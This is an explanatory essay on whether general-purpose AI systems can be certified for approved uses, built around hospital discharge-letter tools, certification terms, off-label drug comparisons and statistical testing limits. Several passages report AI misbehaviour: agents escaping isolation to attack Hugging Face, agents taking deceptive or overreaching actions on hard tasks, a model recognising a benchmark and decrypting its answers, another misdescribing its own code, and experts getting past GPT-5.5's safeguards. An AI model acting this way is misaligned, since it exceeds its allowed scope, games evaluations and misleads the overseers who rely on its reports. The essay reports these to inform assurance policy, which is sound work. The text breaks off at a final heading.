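# Can General-Purpose AI Models Be Certified for Specific Approved Uses?

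## What does it mean to certify a system for an approved use?

Many regulators approve a product for a stated use. Regulators license a drug for particular illnesses, and manufacturers sell a medical device with a written statement of its purpose. Buyers rely on the same arrangement when they ask a supplier for a certificate. General-purpose AI models fit this arrangement badly because one model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The model that summarises a patient's notes can also write software or draft a contract. Developers also replace their models often, sometimes within months. Whether approval by use can still be meaningful for products built on these models depends on what an approval covers.

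A hospital tool that drafts discharge letters is a good test case. These letters, also called discharge summaries, give a patient's family doctor the diagnosis, the course of treatment and the follow-up plan. In April 2025 the University Medical Centre Groningen, in the Netherlands, tested a drafting tool that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, had built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and compares 292 of its drafts with doctors' letters for the same patients. No single organisation controls the whole system, since OpenAI trained the model, Epic chose it and wrote its instructions, and the hospital provides the resulting tool to clinicians.

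### Certificates, authorizations and approved uses

The basic terms come from conformity assessment, which means checking that things meet stated requirements. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, almost anything can be assessed, including a product, a process, a person or an organisation. An attestation is a formal statement that the assessed object fulfils the specified requirements, according to *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X that reprints the standard's definition. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. When a provider attests to its own product, the attestation is called a declaration.

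Certification is an assessor's statement that a defined thing met defined requirements when the assessor examined it. The statement conveys assurance but, according to a note to the ISO definition, gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

Authorization is a decision by a responsible body, such as a regulator or a hospital board, to let people sell or use a system. The body often relies on a certificate but doesn't have to. Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital trust in London, began using an AI discharge-letter tool in August 2025. At a meeting the next month, the team responsible for the tool said it was still discussing the tool's classification with the regulator, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The trust had authorized the tool before anyone had settled whether it was a medical device.

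The approved use is the task, users, setting and conditions for which a body has approved a system. In law it is called the "intended purpose" or "intended use", and legal duties attach to it. It is set out in writing, largely by the manufacturer. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it is found in the instructions for use, labelling and promotional material, not simply in how the product functions.

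The same software can therefore have two different legal statuses. In July 2026, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices issued guidance on tools that turn speech into clinical notes (MHRA, 2026). According to MedDeviceGuide's summary, software that drafts letters for a clinician to review, with no medical purpose, is not a medical device, but it becomes one if its maker markets it as guiding diagnosis and treatment planning. The Groningen team classed their tool as documentation support, outside the European device rules. The London tool does much the same job and is now a registered device in the lowest risk class.

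### Who issues, pays for and relies on a certificate

That lowest class shows how loosely people use the word "certificate". MedDeviceGuide explains that in Great Britain a manufacturer declares a Class I device compliant itself and registers it with the MHRA, and that an outside approved body must take part only from Class IIa upwards. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, a report on an April 2026 talk, says the London tool is Class I and its manufacturer is NHS England, which runs the health service in England. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes TORTUS, a note-taking tool built on a language model, as a self-declared Class I device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* advises hospitals to make sure a product has "the appropriate medical device certification". A buyer who follows that advice may find only the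 manufacturer's own declaration, which does not count as certification in ISO terms.

When an outside assessor issues the certificate, someone has to vouch for the assessor. This is called accreditation, which Gaia-X's *Accreditation* describes as a formal demonstration of competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Accreditation for AI is limited. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the British technology ministry, found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and it left the certification of AI products out of its plans. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is working on accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Such a certificate covers how the company works, so a hospital could not infer from it that a particular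 letter-drafting tool writes good letters.

The firm that wants the certificate normally pays for it, so the assessor has a client who hopes for a pass. This is one reason the ISO vocabulary emphasises independence and impartiality. DSIT also warn that the length and cost of the process can shut smaller firms out.

A wider group of people relies on the result. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association, lists investors, insurers and procurement teams among those who now ask for assurance evidence. For a discharge letter, the group also includes people who did not choose the tool. The hospital buys it and a clinician finalises the draft, but the letter then goes to the patient and the patient's general practitioner, according to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy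 notice*. In the Digital Health News report, the general practitioners' professional college asked for an independent evaluation showing the tool to be at least as safe as current practice before the health service used it more widely.

### The model and the system

In everyday speech, "the AI" can mean either a model, such as GPT-4o, or a system, such as the Groningen drafting tool. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between the two persistently blurred. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the model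 does not include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), any database from which the product retrieves documents, or the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word). The European Union's AI Act is compatible with this division, stating that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

Whether a product works at all can depend on parts outside the model. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter-drafting pipeline built on GPT-4 at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The model's standard content filter blocked some prompts because it classed their language as violent, so the pipeline returned refusals instead of letters. The refusals stopped being an obstacle after the team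 replaced the filter settings, without retraining the model.

Only a system can be approved for a use, because a use involves users, a setting and a task, and a model's parameters have none of these until someone builds a product around them. An assessor can certify facts about a model, such as its score on a fixed examination, but those facts do not establish how the letter tool behaves. Sun and colleagues point out that a model may pass rigorous safety assessments and the system built on it may still behave in ways that do not match them. Certifiers already work at the level of the whole product. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried out a certification procedure on software that recognises emotions in faces. They had to look for an AI component inside a larger system because the procedure requires a well-defined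 object.

Commercial labels are a poor guide to where a model ends and a system begins. Developers often sell a "model" that already includes safety filters and a system prompt. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4. An assessor therefore has to list the parts, whatever the seller calls the product. The model is one of those parts, so if Epic replaces it with another, the hospital has a different system even though the screen looks the same.

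### The form of the claim

A certificate for an approved use states that a system met a given requirement on a given date. It specifies the system's version and configuration, its use, and the conditions of use. Security evaluators call the product in that exact version and configuration the target of evaluation. Nobody has issued such a certificate for the Groningen tool, but Mehri and colleagues report enough to draft one.

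| Part of the claim | What it fixes | The Groningen tool |
|---|---|---|
| Version V | The product and the model inside it | Epic's Drafted Hospital Course tool, running GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service |
| Configuration C | Instructions, settings and connected parts | Epic's standard prompt; temperature 0; no internet access and no retrieval from outside sources |
| Use U | The task | Drafting, in Dutch, the section of a discharge letter that recounts the hospital stay |
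| Conditions E | Users, patients, setting and safeguards | Inpatients of one academic hospital with about 1,300 beds; clinicians must review and edit every draft |
| Requirement R | The standard to meet | Blinded clinicians' total scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness show no significant difference from those of doctors' letters |
| Date D | When the assessor found this | April 2025 |

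Each row presents a difficulty. "GPT-4o" is less specific than "gpt-4-1106", the label Carenzo and colleagues give for their model, which identifies a particular release. Epic selects and maintains the model, and the hospital's researchers could not change it. The prompt is Epic's trade secret, so the hospital could not write out its full configuration, and an assessor would need Epic's cooperation to do so.

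The table lists the conditions of daily use, in which clinicians have to review and edit the text. The researchers ran the test with editing switched off to judge the raw output. That was a sensible way to study the drafts, but a certificate for daily use based on this test would rely on evidence gathered under different conditions.

Whether the tool passes depends mostly on the requirement. The drafts and the doctors' letters both had a median total of 14 points out of 15, with no significant difference, so the tool meets the requirement in the table. It would fail a stricter one, because both reviewers trusted the doctor's letter in 95.5% of cases but the tool's draft in only 85.3%, and the drafts also scored lower on completeness. The pass is also weaker evidence than it seems, since failing to find a difference does not prove that two things are equal. To show that a tool is no worse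 than doctors, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would tolerate.

A later London study did set such a margin. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study compared 645 drafts by GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 649 summaries written by clinicians, and that the drafts comfortably met the test. Reviewers gave 26.2% of the drafts a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. The tool would therefore pass a requirement to do no worse than clinicians. It would fail a requirement that no more than one summary in ten reach that harm score, and the clinicians would miss that limit by more.

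The certificate's claim describes how the system performed in a past test, but a hospital wants to know how it will perform next month. ISO vocabulary has separate terms for confirming the two. Verification confirms the truth of claims about things that have already happened, while validation confirms "plausibility for a specific intended use". Anyone who relies on a certificate for a particular use needs both an accurate record of the test and good grounds for expecting similar results in that use.

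### Four conditions for a meaningful certificate

A certificate of this form is meaningful if its claim is precise enough to be false, the evidence supports the claim, someone can enforce its limits, and the claim is still true when people rely on it.

The requirement "suitable for clinical documentation" is too imprecise, because no test result could contradict it. Carenzo and colleagues used a more precise one, asking doctors about each letter, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" Of nine letters in the final test, doctors would have signed three as they stood, five with minor changes and one not at all. The success rate still depends on whether the requirement allows minor changes. It is eight in nine if it does and three in nine if it doesn't.

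Nine letters are also very few. The study's 95% confidence interval for the share that doctors would refuse runs from 2% to 43%, and the researchers ask for a larger trial. The Groningen study had far more cases, but it also left many out. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week of the study, and only 300 of them had a finished doctor's letter to compare with. The researchers then excluded eight cases, including six in which the tool had failed to generate a text, which a hospital concerned with reliability would want counted.

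Limits apply to people as well as software. The Groningen claim holds only if clinicians review and edit the drafts. It is much easier for a hospital to make them click a button before a letter goes out than to make them read the letter. Anna Steere, head of the organisation Understanding Data, told Digital Health News that mistakes could be missed if clinicians over-rely on the tool and stop checking carefully. The software also needs limits, because GPT-4o can do much more than summarise a hospital stay.

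The remaining difficulty is that test results can go out of date. Mehri and colleagues published in April 2026 on a test from April 2025, and Epic was free to change the model in between. Approval can deal with this in two basic ways. Point-in-time approval rests on a single assessment that others then rely on for a fixed period. An assessor might certify the letter tool in April 2025 and let the certificate stand for three years. Continuous assurance gathers evidence throughout a product's use and makes approval depend on what the evidence shows. The hospital might have clinicians score a sample of letters every month and withdraw the tool if the scores fell below the requirement. British policy is taking up elements of continuous assurance. In October 2026, National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reported that the government was introducing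 monitoring of AI medical devices over their whole lifecycle.

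## Why do abilities outside the approved use matter?

If a hospital's approval covers only discharge letters, anything else its letter-drafting tool can do, such as answering medical questions or composing a fraudulent email, is an unlisted capability. A sceptic about certification can argue from such capabilities as follows:

1. An approval covers one use, such as drafting discharge letters.
2. The system can do much besides that use.
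3. Users, attackers or the system itself can bring those other abilities into play.
4. The approval therefore does not limit the harm that the system can do.

An approval covers one use. The reviewers in Groningen scored letters, and their scores don't measure how well the same tool would answer a question about drug doses. But an approval can also include requirements for how the tool handles other requests. An assessor could check that the tool declines them, so it is important to know whether a model can reliably stay within its scope.

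The model has these other abilities, but the system built on it may not. If clinicians cannot add their own instructions to the Groningen tool's standard prompt, they cannot use most of GPT-4o's abilities. Adding a chat box or a web search would change that, even if the model stayed the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, notes that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system can do, so evidence from one configuration may leave important questions about another unanswered. Developers may also fail to anticipate every application of a model, so an assessor cannot simply list the capabilities outside the approved use and test each one.

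The sceptic's conclusion also requires the unstated assumption that only the approval limits the harm. Other laws, access controls and security software may limit it too. How much they help depends on how the harm occurs.

### Three routes to harm

Off-label use means using an approved product for a purpose its approval does not cover. The user usually means no harm. A junior doctor might ask a tool approved for drafting letters which antibiotic to prescribe, and get a fluent answer even though nobody has evaluated the tool on such questions. The hospital's approval could even make this worse if the doctor takes it as a reason to trust the tool in general.

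Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, because a harmful request often looks like a harmless one. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), whether an output is harmful depends, for most requests, on who asked for it and why. The paper proposes controlling who can get specialised knowledge from a model. A hospital can do this well because it knows who its staff are, whereas the operator of a public chatbot may know almost nothing about its users. Safeguards inside the product are less dependable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, took six hours to find a general way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that AISI could not properly check the final version after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

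An agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, can also cause harm by taking steps that the task did not call for. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

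METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to complete it, but it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. For someone approving an agent, the best-documented danger is therefore that it will go too far in pursuing its assigned job. A check at the start of the job may miss this. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) cites Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who thinks that a long-running task can create new risks as it proceeds and that each change in what the system can do should prompt a reassessment.

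The letter tool creates few opportunities for this kind of harm because it produces a piece of text and stops. A hospital agent that could read records, order tests and send messages would create many more.

### Why evaluation worked better for older systems

Older AI products had far fewer abilities outside their approved use. A credit-scoring model takes facts about an applicant and returns a score. An employer might misuse that score to choose staff, but nobody can get the model to write a threatening letter. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers designed their methods around task-specific systems like this one, and that some of those methods fail for general-purpose AI.

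Developers train a task-specific system on past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. They hold some cases back and use them to test the system's predictions. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make such evaluations useful:

- They are targeted, because the system has a clear objective and the evaluator can measure how well it meets it.
- They are well scoped, because the evaluator can define the system's inputs and uses, and can assume that it will operate only within them.
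- They are reproducible, because a different evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and measures can repeat the test.

General-purpose models lack these properties because of how developers build them. A language model learns by predicting missing words in huge amounts of text, but hardly anyone wants a product that does only that. This leaves evaluators with no obvious task to measure, so they test broad capabilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between these capabilities and performance on specific real-world tasks "often quite tenuous".

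General-purpose models have too many uses for their scope to be defined. The same model can help a company choose between job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use brings different risks. Results are also hard to reproduce, because the wording of a prompt or some further training can make a model behave very differently on what seems to be the same task. Further training for a single task does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues still class the resulting model as general-purpose because it rests on the same broad foundation.

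Wang and colleagues also object to testing a model for harm in isolation because, they say, this leaves out how people use the model, how companies build it into products and how organisations work around it, all of which affect the actual harm. A Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm before releasing it, but the governor vetoed the bill.

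Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators control uses rather than models. A model's many applications have little in common except technical properties, such as the amount of computation used in training, and these are poor guides to harm. A rule based on computation could exempt a misinformation bot that needed little of it and restrict a harmless climate model that needed a lot.

Technical rules also encourage companies to design around them. When European legislation singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and may be just as risky. Rules about the use or its consequences are harder to escape this way, and regulators already have such rules for hiring, lending and housing. Wang and colleagues would accept rules aimed at the technology itself only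 if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and use-based rules are impractical. They would also require the risk to be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.

Their criticism is mainly about evaluating models, so it is a weaker objection to certifying a whole system. Doctors can say what a good discharge letter contains, which gives the evaluator a standard to test against. The test is also easier to repeat if the supplier keeps the prompt and settings fixed. The sceptic's argument is strongest on scope, which is harder to establish. An evaluator can assume that a credit-scoring model will only produce scores, but has to show that something restricts a letter-writing tool to letters.

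### Does the danger belong to the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on their site AI as Normal Technology, takes the case for looking at uses further. It argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The file does the damage, and the model has no access to it. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary emails.

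They make a similar point about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that defences should sit mainly where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already do.

If this is right, the sceptic is asking too much of a certificate. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. By that measure, a hospital tool that could write phishing emails would add very little risk, since anyone can get one from a public chatbot. The same tool could add a lot of risk by giving unreliable advice about antibiotics, because people in the hospital would act on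 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is primarily about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They also think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images to prevent sexual images of people who have not consented, even though the model cannot detect consent. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that a filter against such images of real people could be a justified rule about the technology.

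Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. Some developers' rules fit this view. OpenAI's safety framework defines a "critical" cybersecurity risk partly by whether a model equipped with tools can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains. This threshold depends on what the model can do, so it would apply equally to a model sold for writing poems.

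The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that some dangers do not depend on the approved use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack primarily to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The prototype was not a product and had no approved use, so a regulator who examined products before sale would not have examined it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) had already argued that many proposals for regulating advanced AI do not address the realities of creating it safely.

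The incident also shows a limit to the phishing argument, which depends on the model lacking information about what its output is for. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, so they had the relevant information, and they carried out the harmful steps themselves. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who were writing mainly about people misusing models, but it means their best argument gives little reassurance about agents.

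In their more recent *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment (training models to behave as intended) is only one, and they want society's resilience to become central. Approval by use could be another of these defences. A hospital can use it to judge whether a tool writes good letters, but abilities that are dangerous in any product would need another measure, perhaps a law aimed at models.

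### The comparison with computers and medicines

Defenders of approval by use can reply that society already accepts many products that do more than their listed use, such as computers and their operating systems. Wang and colleagues point out that the law does not hold computer makers liable for harms people plan on laptops, or telephone makers liable for crimes people organise by phone. Makers of general tools, including model developers, cannot foresee most of what people will do with their products. Wang and colleagues do not think this exempts model developers from responsibility, because developers keep control over the systems they release.

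The comparison with computers is weaker when it comes to skill. An operating system runs programs that someone has written, so an attacker has to write a harmful program or get one. A general-purpose model can supply part of the skill on request, and an agent can also choose the steps. Laptops also don't usually come with a claim that they are fit for one medical task. The example of computers shows that people tolerate general tools, but it is weak evidence of what a certificate for one use is worth.

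Medicines are a closer comparison because regulators approve them for specific uses and doctors may lawfully prescribe them for others. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies market a drug only for its approved uses but leaves prescribing to doctors' judgement.

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label. An American survey from 2001 found that 21% of prescriptions for the drugs it covered were off-label (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025, *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*). In Quebec, the figure was 11.8% of about 151,000 prescriptions between 2005 and 2010 (HMP Global Learning Network). Among children in hospital, a pooled analysis of 45 studies from around the world found that 56% of prescriptions were for off-label or unlicensed drugs (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*).

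The evidence for these prescriptions is often weak. In the American survey, 73% of the off-label prescriptions lacked scientific support, according to *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, and in Quebec 80.9% lacked strong support. *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines* (Kateel, Hegde and Holla, 2025) examined 486 drugs that the World Health Organization considers essential and found that 60% had at least one documented off-label use. Only 11% of those uses had the highest grade of evidence, yet 64% appeared in clinical guidelines. Medical experts evidently endorse many uses that have not been approved by a regulator or tested in a strong trial.

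Patients appear to be harmed more often when they take drugs for unapproved, or off-label, uses. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec and found 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months for approved uses and 19.7 for off-label uses. The rate was 21.7 for off-label uses that lacked strong evidence. After statistical adjustment, the off-label risk was still 44% higher, though patients who receive drugs off-label may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

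These findings partly support approval by use. Doctors often prescribe off-label, but approved uses still have better evidence and, in Quebec, fewer adverse events. An approval can therefore be informative even if it doesn't confine a product to its approved use. Some off-label prescribing is also valuable, particularly for children and pregnant women, whom researchers have historically left out of trials. A rule that blocked every unlisted use of an AI system could similarly prevent valuable uses.

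The history of medicines also suggests that suppliers may not test unlisted uses. The FDA approved trazodone in 1981 for depression. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label and most of those for insomnia. Specialists disagree about whether it helps people sleep. Off-label spending on the drug that year came to about $247 million, while a trial of the kind needed for FDA approval typically costs $19 million. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for such a trial, because a bad result would cut their sales and a good result could attract competitors to a drug that is already generic. The supplier of an AI tool that sells well for an untested purpose would have much the same incentive not to test it.

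The comparison with off-label drug use also fails because a language model's unlisted uses can be much further from its approved use. Kateel and colleagues found that most off-label uses stay in the same area of medicine as the approved one, and they suggest that this is safer because doctors can draw on what they know of how the drug works. A drug is also the same chemical in every use, so some knowledge of its side effects carries over. But good results on discharge letters do little to predict whether a language model will write secure software.

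A doctor also judges whether a medicine is suitable for the patient. Clinicians can make a similar judgment when they use a letter tool for some other medical purpose, but they are no better placed than anyone else to judge its legal advice. When an agent takes an unrequested step, there may be no human decision.

Monitoring could work better for AI than for drugs. Regulators learn about the side effects of off-label prescribing partly from the databases of voluntary reports that *Off-Label Medication* describes, whereas a company that hosts a model can inspect users' requests directly. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that detecting misuse after it happens was far easier than building safety into the model, but they found that developers had published too little to show how well this detection worked.

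Medicines are also subject to controls that do not depend on the approved use. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that trazodone may appeal to doctors and patients partly because, unlike approved insomnia drugs, it is not a controlled substance. American law restricts controlled substances because people can abuse them, and the restrictions apply whatever condition the doctor is treating. Drug regulators therefore do not rely only on approval for specific uses to deal with potential misuse.

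## How much testing does a claim about one use need?

A hospital that buys a letter-drafting tool wants to know how often the tool will make a dangerous mistake, such as leaving out a drug the patient must keep taking. Testers can check only a sample of letters. If they find no dangerous mistakes in 300 letters, the true rate may be zero, but it could also be 1 in 200 if the sample missed the bad letters by luck. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test that finds no dangerous mistakes.

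### The arithmetic of a clean test

Let p be the chance that any one letter contains the mistake. If the letters are independent of each other and typical of real use, the chance that n letters are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note for surgeons, calls this the rule of three and credits the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. A new operation that has harmed none of its first 30 patients could still harm about one in ten. The rule overstates the limit for very small samples. For nine error-free letters, it gives 33%, while the exact calculation gives 28%.

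Testing against a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000, the point at which a system failing exactly 1 time in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of producing at most one failure. The last column of the table shows how long the Groningen hospital would take to discharge enough patients for a run with no failures, at the 1,065 a week that Mehri and colleagues recorded.

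| Limit to show | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure | Time to collect a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | A few hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 28 weeks |

The Groningen reviewers scored 292 drafts for quality and did not count dangerous omissions. If they had checked for them and found none, the upper limit on the rate would have been about 1%, which still allows 11 letters with dangerous omissions a week at that hospital. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about one every nine weeks, but establishing it would take about 30,000 letters with no such omissions found. Reviewing that many letters is harder than collecting them. If two clinicians spent ten minutes each on every letter, the review would take 10,000 hours of their time.

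Testers also have to set the number of tests in advance. Suppose they plan 30,000 tests, find one failure, and continue to 47,000, hoping to find no more. A tool that fails exactly once in 10,000 letters would pass this two-stage test almost 8% of the time instead of 5%. A supplier who is paying for the test has an incentive to ask for the second stage.

### Requests outside the approved use

The limit holds only for cases like those in the test. Let q be the share of real requests that fall outside the approved use, and let p_in and p_out be the failure rates inside and outside it. Then:

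overall failure rate = (1 − q) · p_in + q · p_out

Suppose, for illustration, that the tool meets its limit exactly, so p_in is 0.01%. Suppose also that 2% of requests fall outside the approved use and that the tool fails on 5% of those. The overall failure rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the certified figure, and the outside requests cause about 91% of the failures. Testing more letters would hardly help, because the overall rate would still be 0.1% if the tool never failed on a letter. To keep the overall rate within twice the certified figure, the hospital would have to limit outside requests to about 1 in 500 or make the tool decline most of them.

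The certificate would still be true of the letters, but it would be a poor guide to what happens in the hospital. Requests outside the claim can also arrive without a chat box. The Groningen claim covers Dutch letters for one hospital's inpatients, so a record transferred from elsewhere could fall outside it. Nobody can measure q before people start using the product, which is one reason to monitor it after release.

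### What safety engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft engineers, whose requirements are far stricter, had already found the limits of this method. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would wait over 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

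Butler and Finelli looked for ways to reduce the testing needed and found none that worked. Programmers can repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but for one experimental program the trend implied that 23 repairs would be needed, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Separate teams can also write several versions of a program, with the system using the majority's answer. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

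Butler and Finelli think engineers must therefore either accept a lower standard that they can measure or give up measurement by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. They call for "credible" methods of building software. As candidates, they discuss running several versions of a program that vote on the output, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program matches its specification). They concede that for the most critical systems, engineers must choose between such methods by extrapolation or by reasoning without experiments.

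Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what a tester is entitled to believe. By their analysis, a tester who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To expect a million hours without failure after that test, the tester must have more or less expected them beforehand. A good record in earlier projects adds little. After nine successes in nine projects, the estimated chance that the tenth succeeds is only 10 in 11. Repairing a fault doesn't establish that the program is reliable either, because the repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can show that it hasn't.

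Littlewood and Strigini recommend that engineers keep designs simple and put safety functions in small subsystems that assessors can analyse separately. Where possible, engineers should also design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never credit safety-critical software with failing less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant must have other protection as well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

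A useful certificate for the letter tool is still possible, because the tool doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could verify even their aircraft standard in 1.3 years if the system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. They add that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it, as it does with letters. The 1993 results are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to certify that an agent will almost never take a catastrophic step.

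### Why language models strain the assumptions

Testers need to know what the real inputs will be to sample them fairly. For the letter tool, they can sample last month's discharges. A general assistant accepts free text, images and sound, as Wang and colleagues point out, and before release there are no real requests to sample. Handling one request correctly is also weak evidence that the assistant will handle a similar one. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software, unlike a steel beam, can fail on a particular combination of inputs without a visible build-up of stress.

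In a long conversation, each reply depends on what came before, so each test should be a whole conversation. If a system failed on 1 reply in 10,000 and the rate stayed constant, a 50-reply conversation would go wrong about 1 time in 200. The rate may well vary, and Butler and Finelli note that testers would then have to estimate it separately for each stage of operation, which takes even more testing.

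Chance can also affect the wording, so the same record may yield a good letter on one run and a bad one on the next. Testers who run 300 records 100 times each get 30,000 letters, but those letters are not all independent tests. If mistakes depend mainly on the record, the testers have in effect tested only 300 patients and can claim a limit of about 1%.

Test questions also leak, which researchers call contamination. A model that met a question and its answer in training may recall the answer without being able to do the task. Leaks can also affect a test while it is running. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers to the test had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, and in some cases the Claude Opus 4.6 model recognised the test and decrypted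 its answers. Private hospital records make a safer test than a public benchmark, but only until the supplier has seen them and adjusted its prompt to fit them.

Someone also has to recognise each failure. If a grader misses half of them, a clean run of 30,000 letters supports a limit of only 1 in 5,000. If a grader wrongly flags one good letter in 1,000, the same run produces about 30 false alarms, while a tool that fails once in 10,000 letters would produce about three real failures. Automated graders make such errors. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for sabotage in tests of four AI models, and every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) nearly made the opposite mistake of dismissing correct flags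 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as grader errors, but closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

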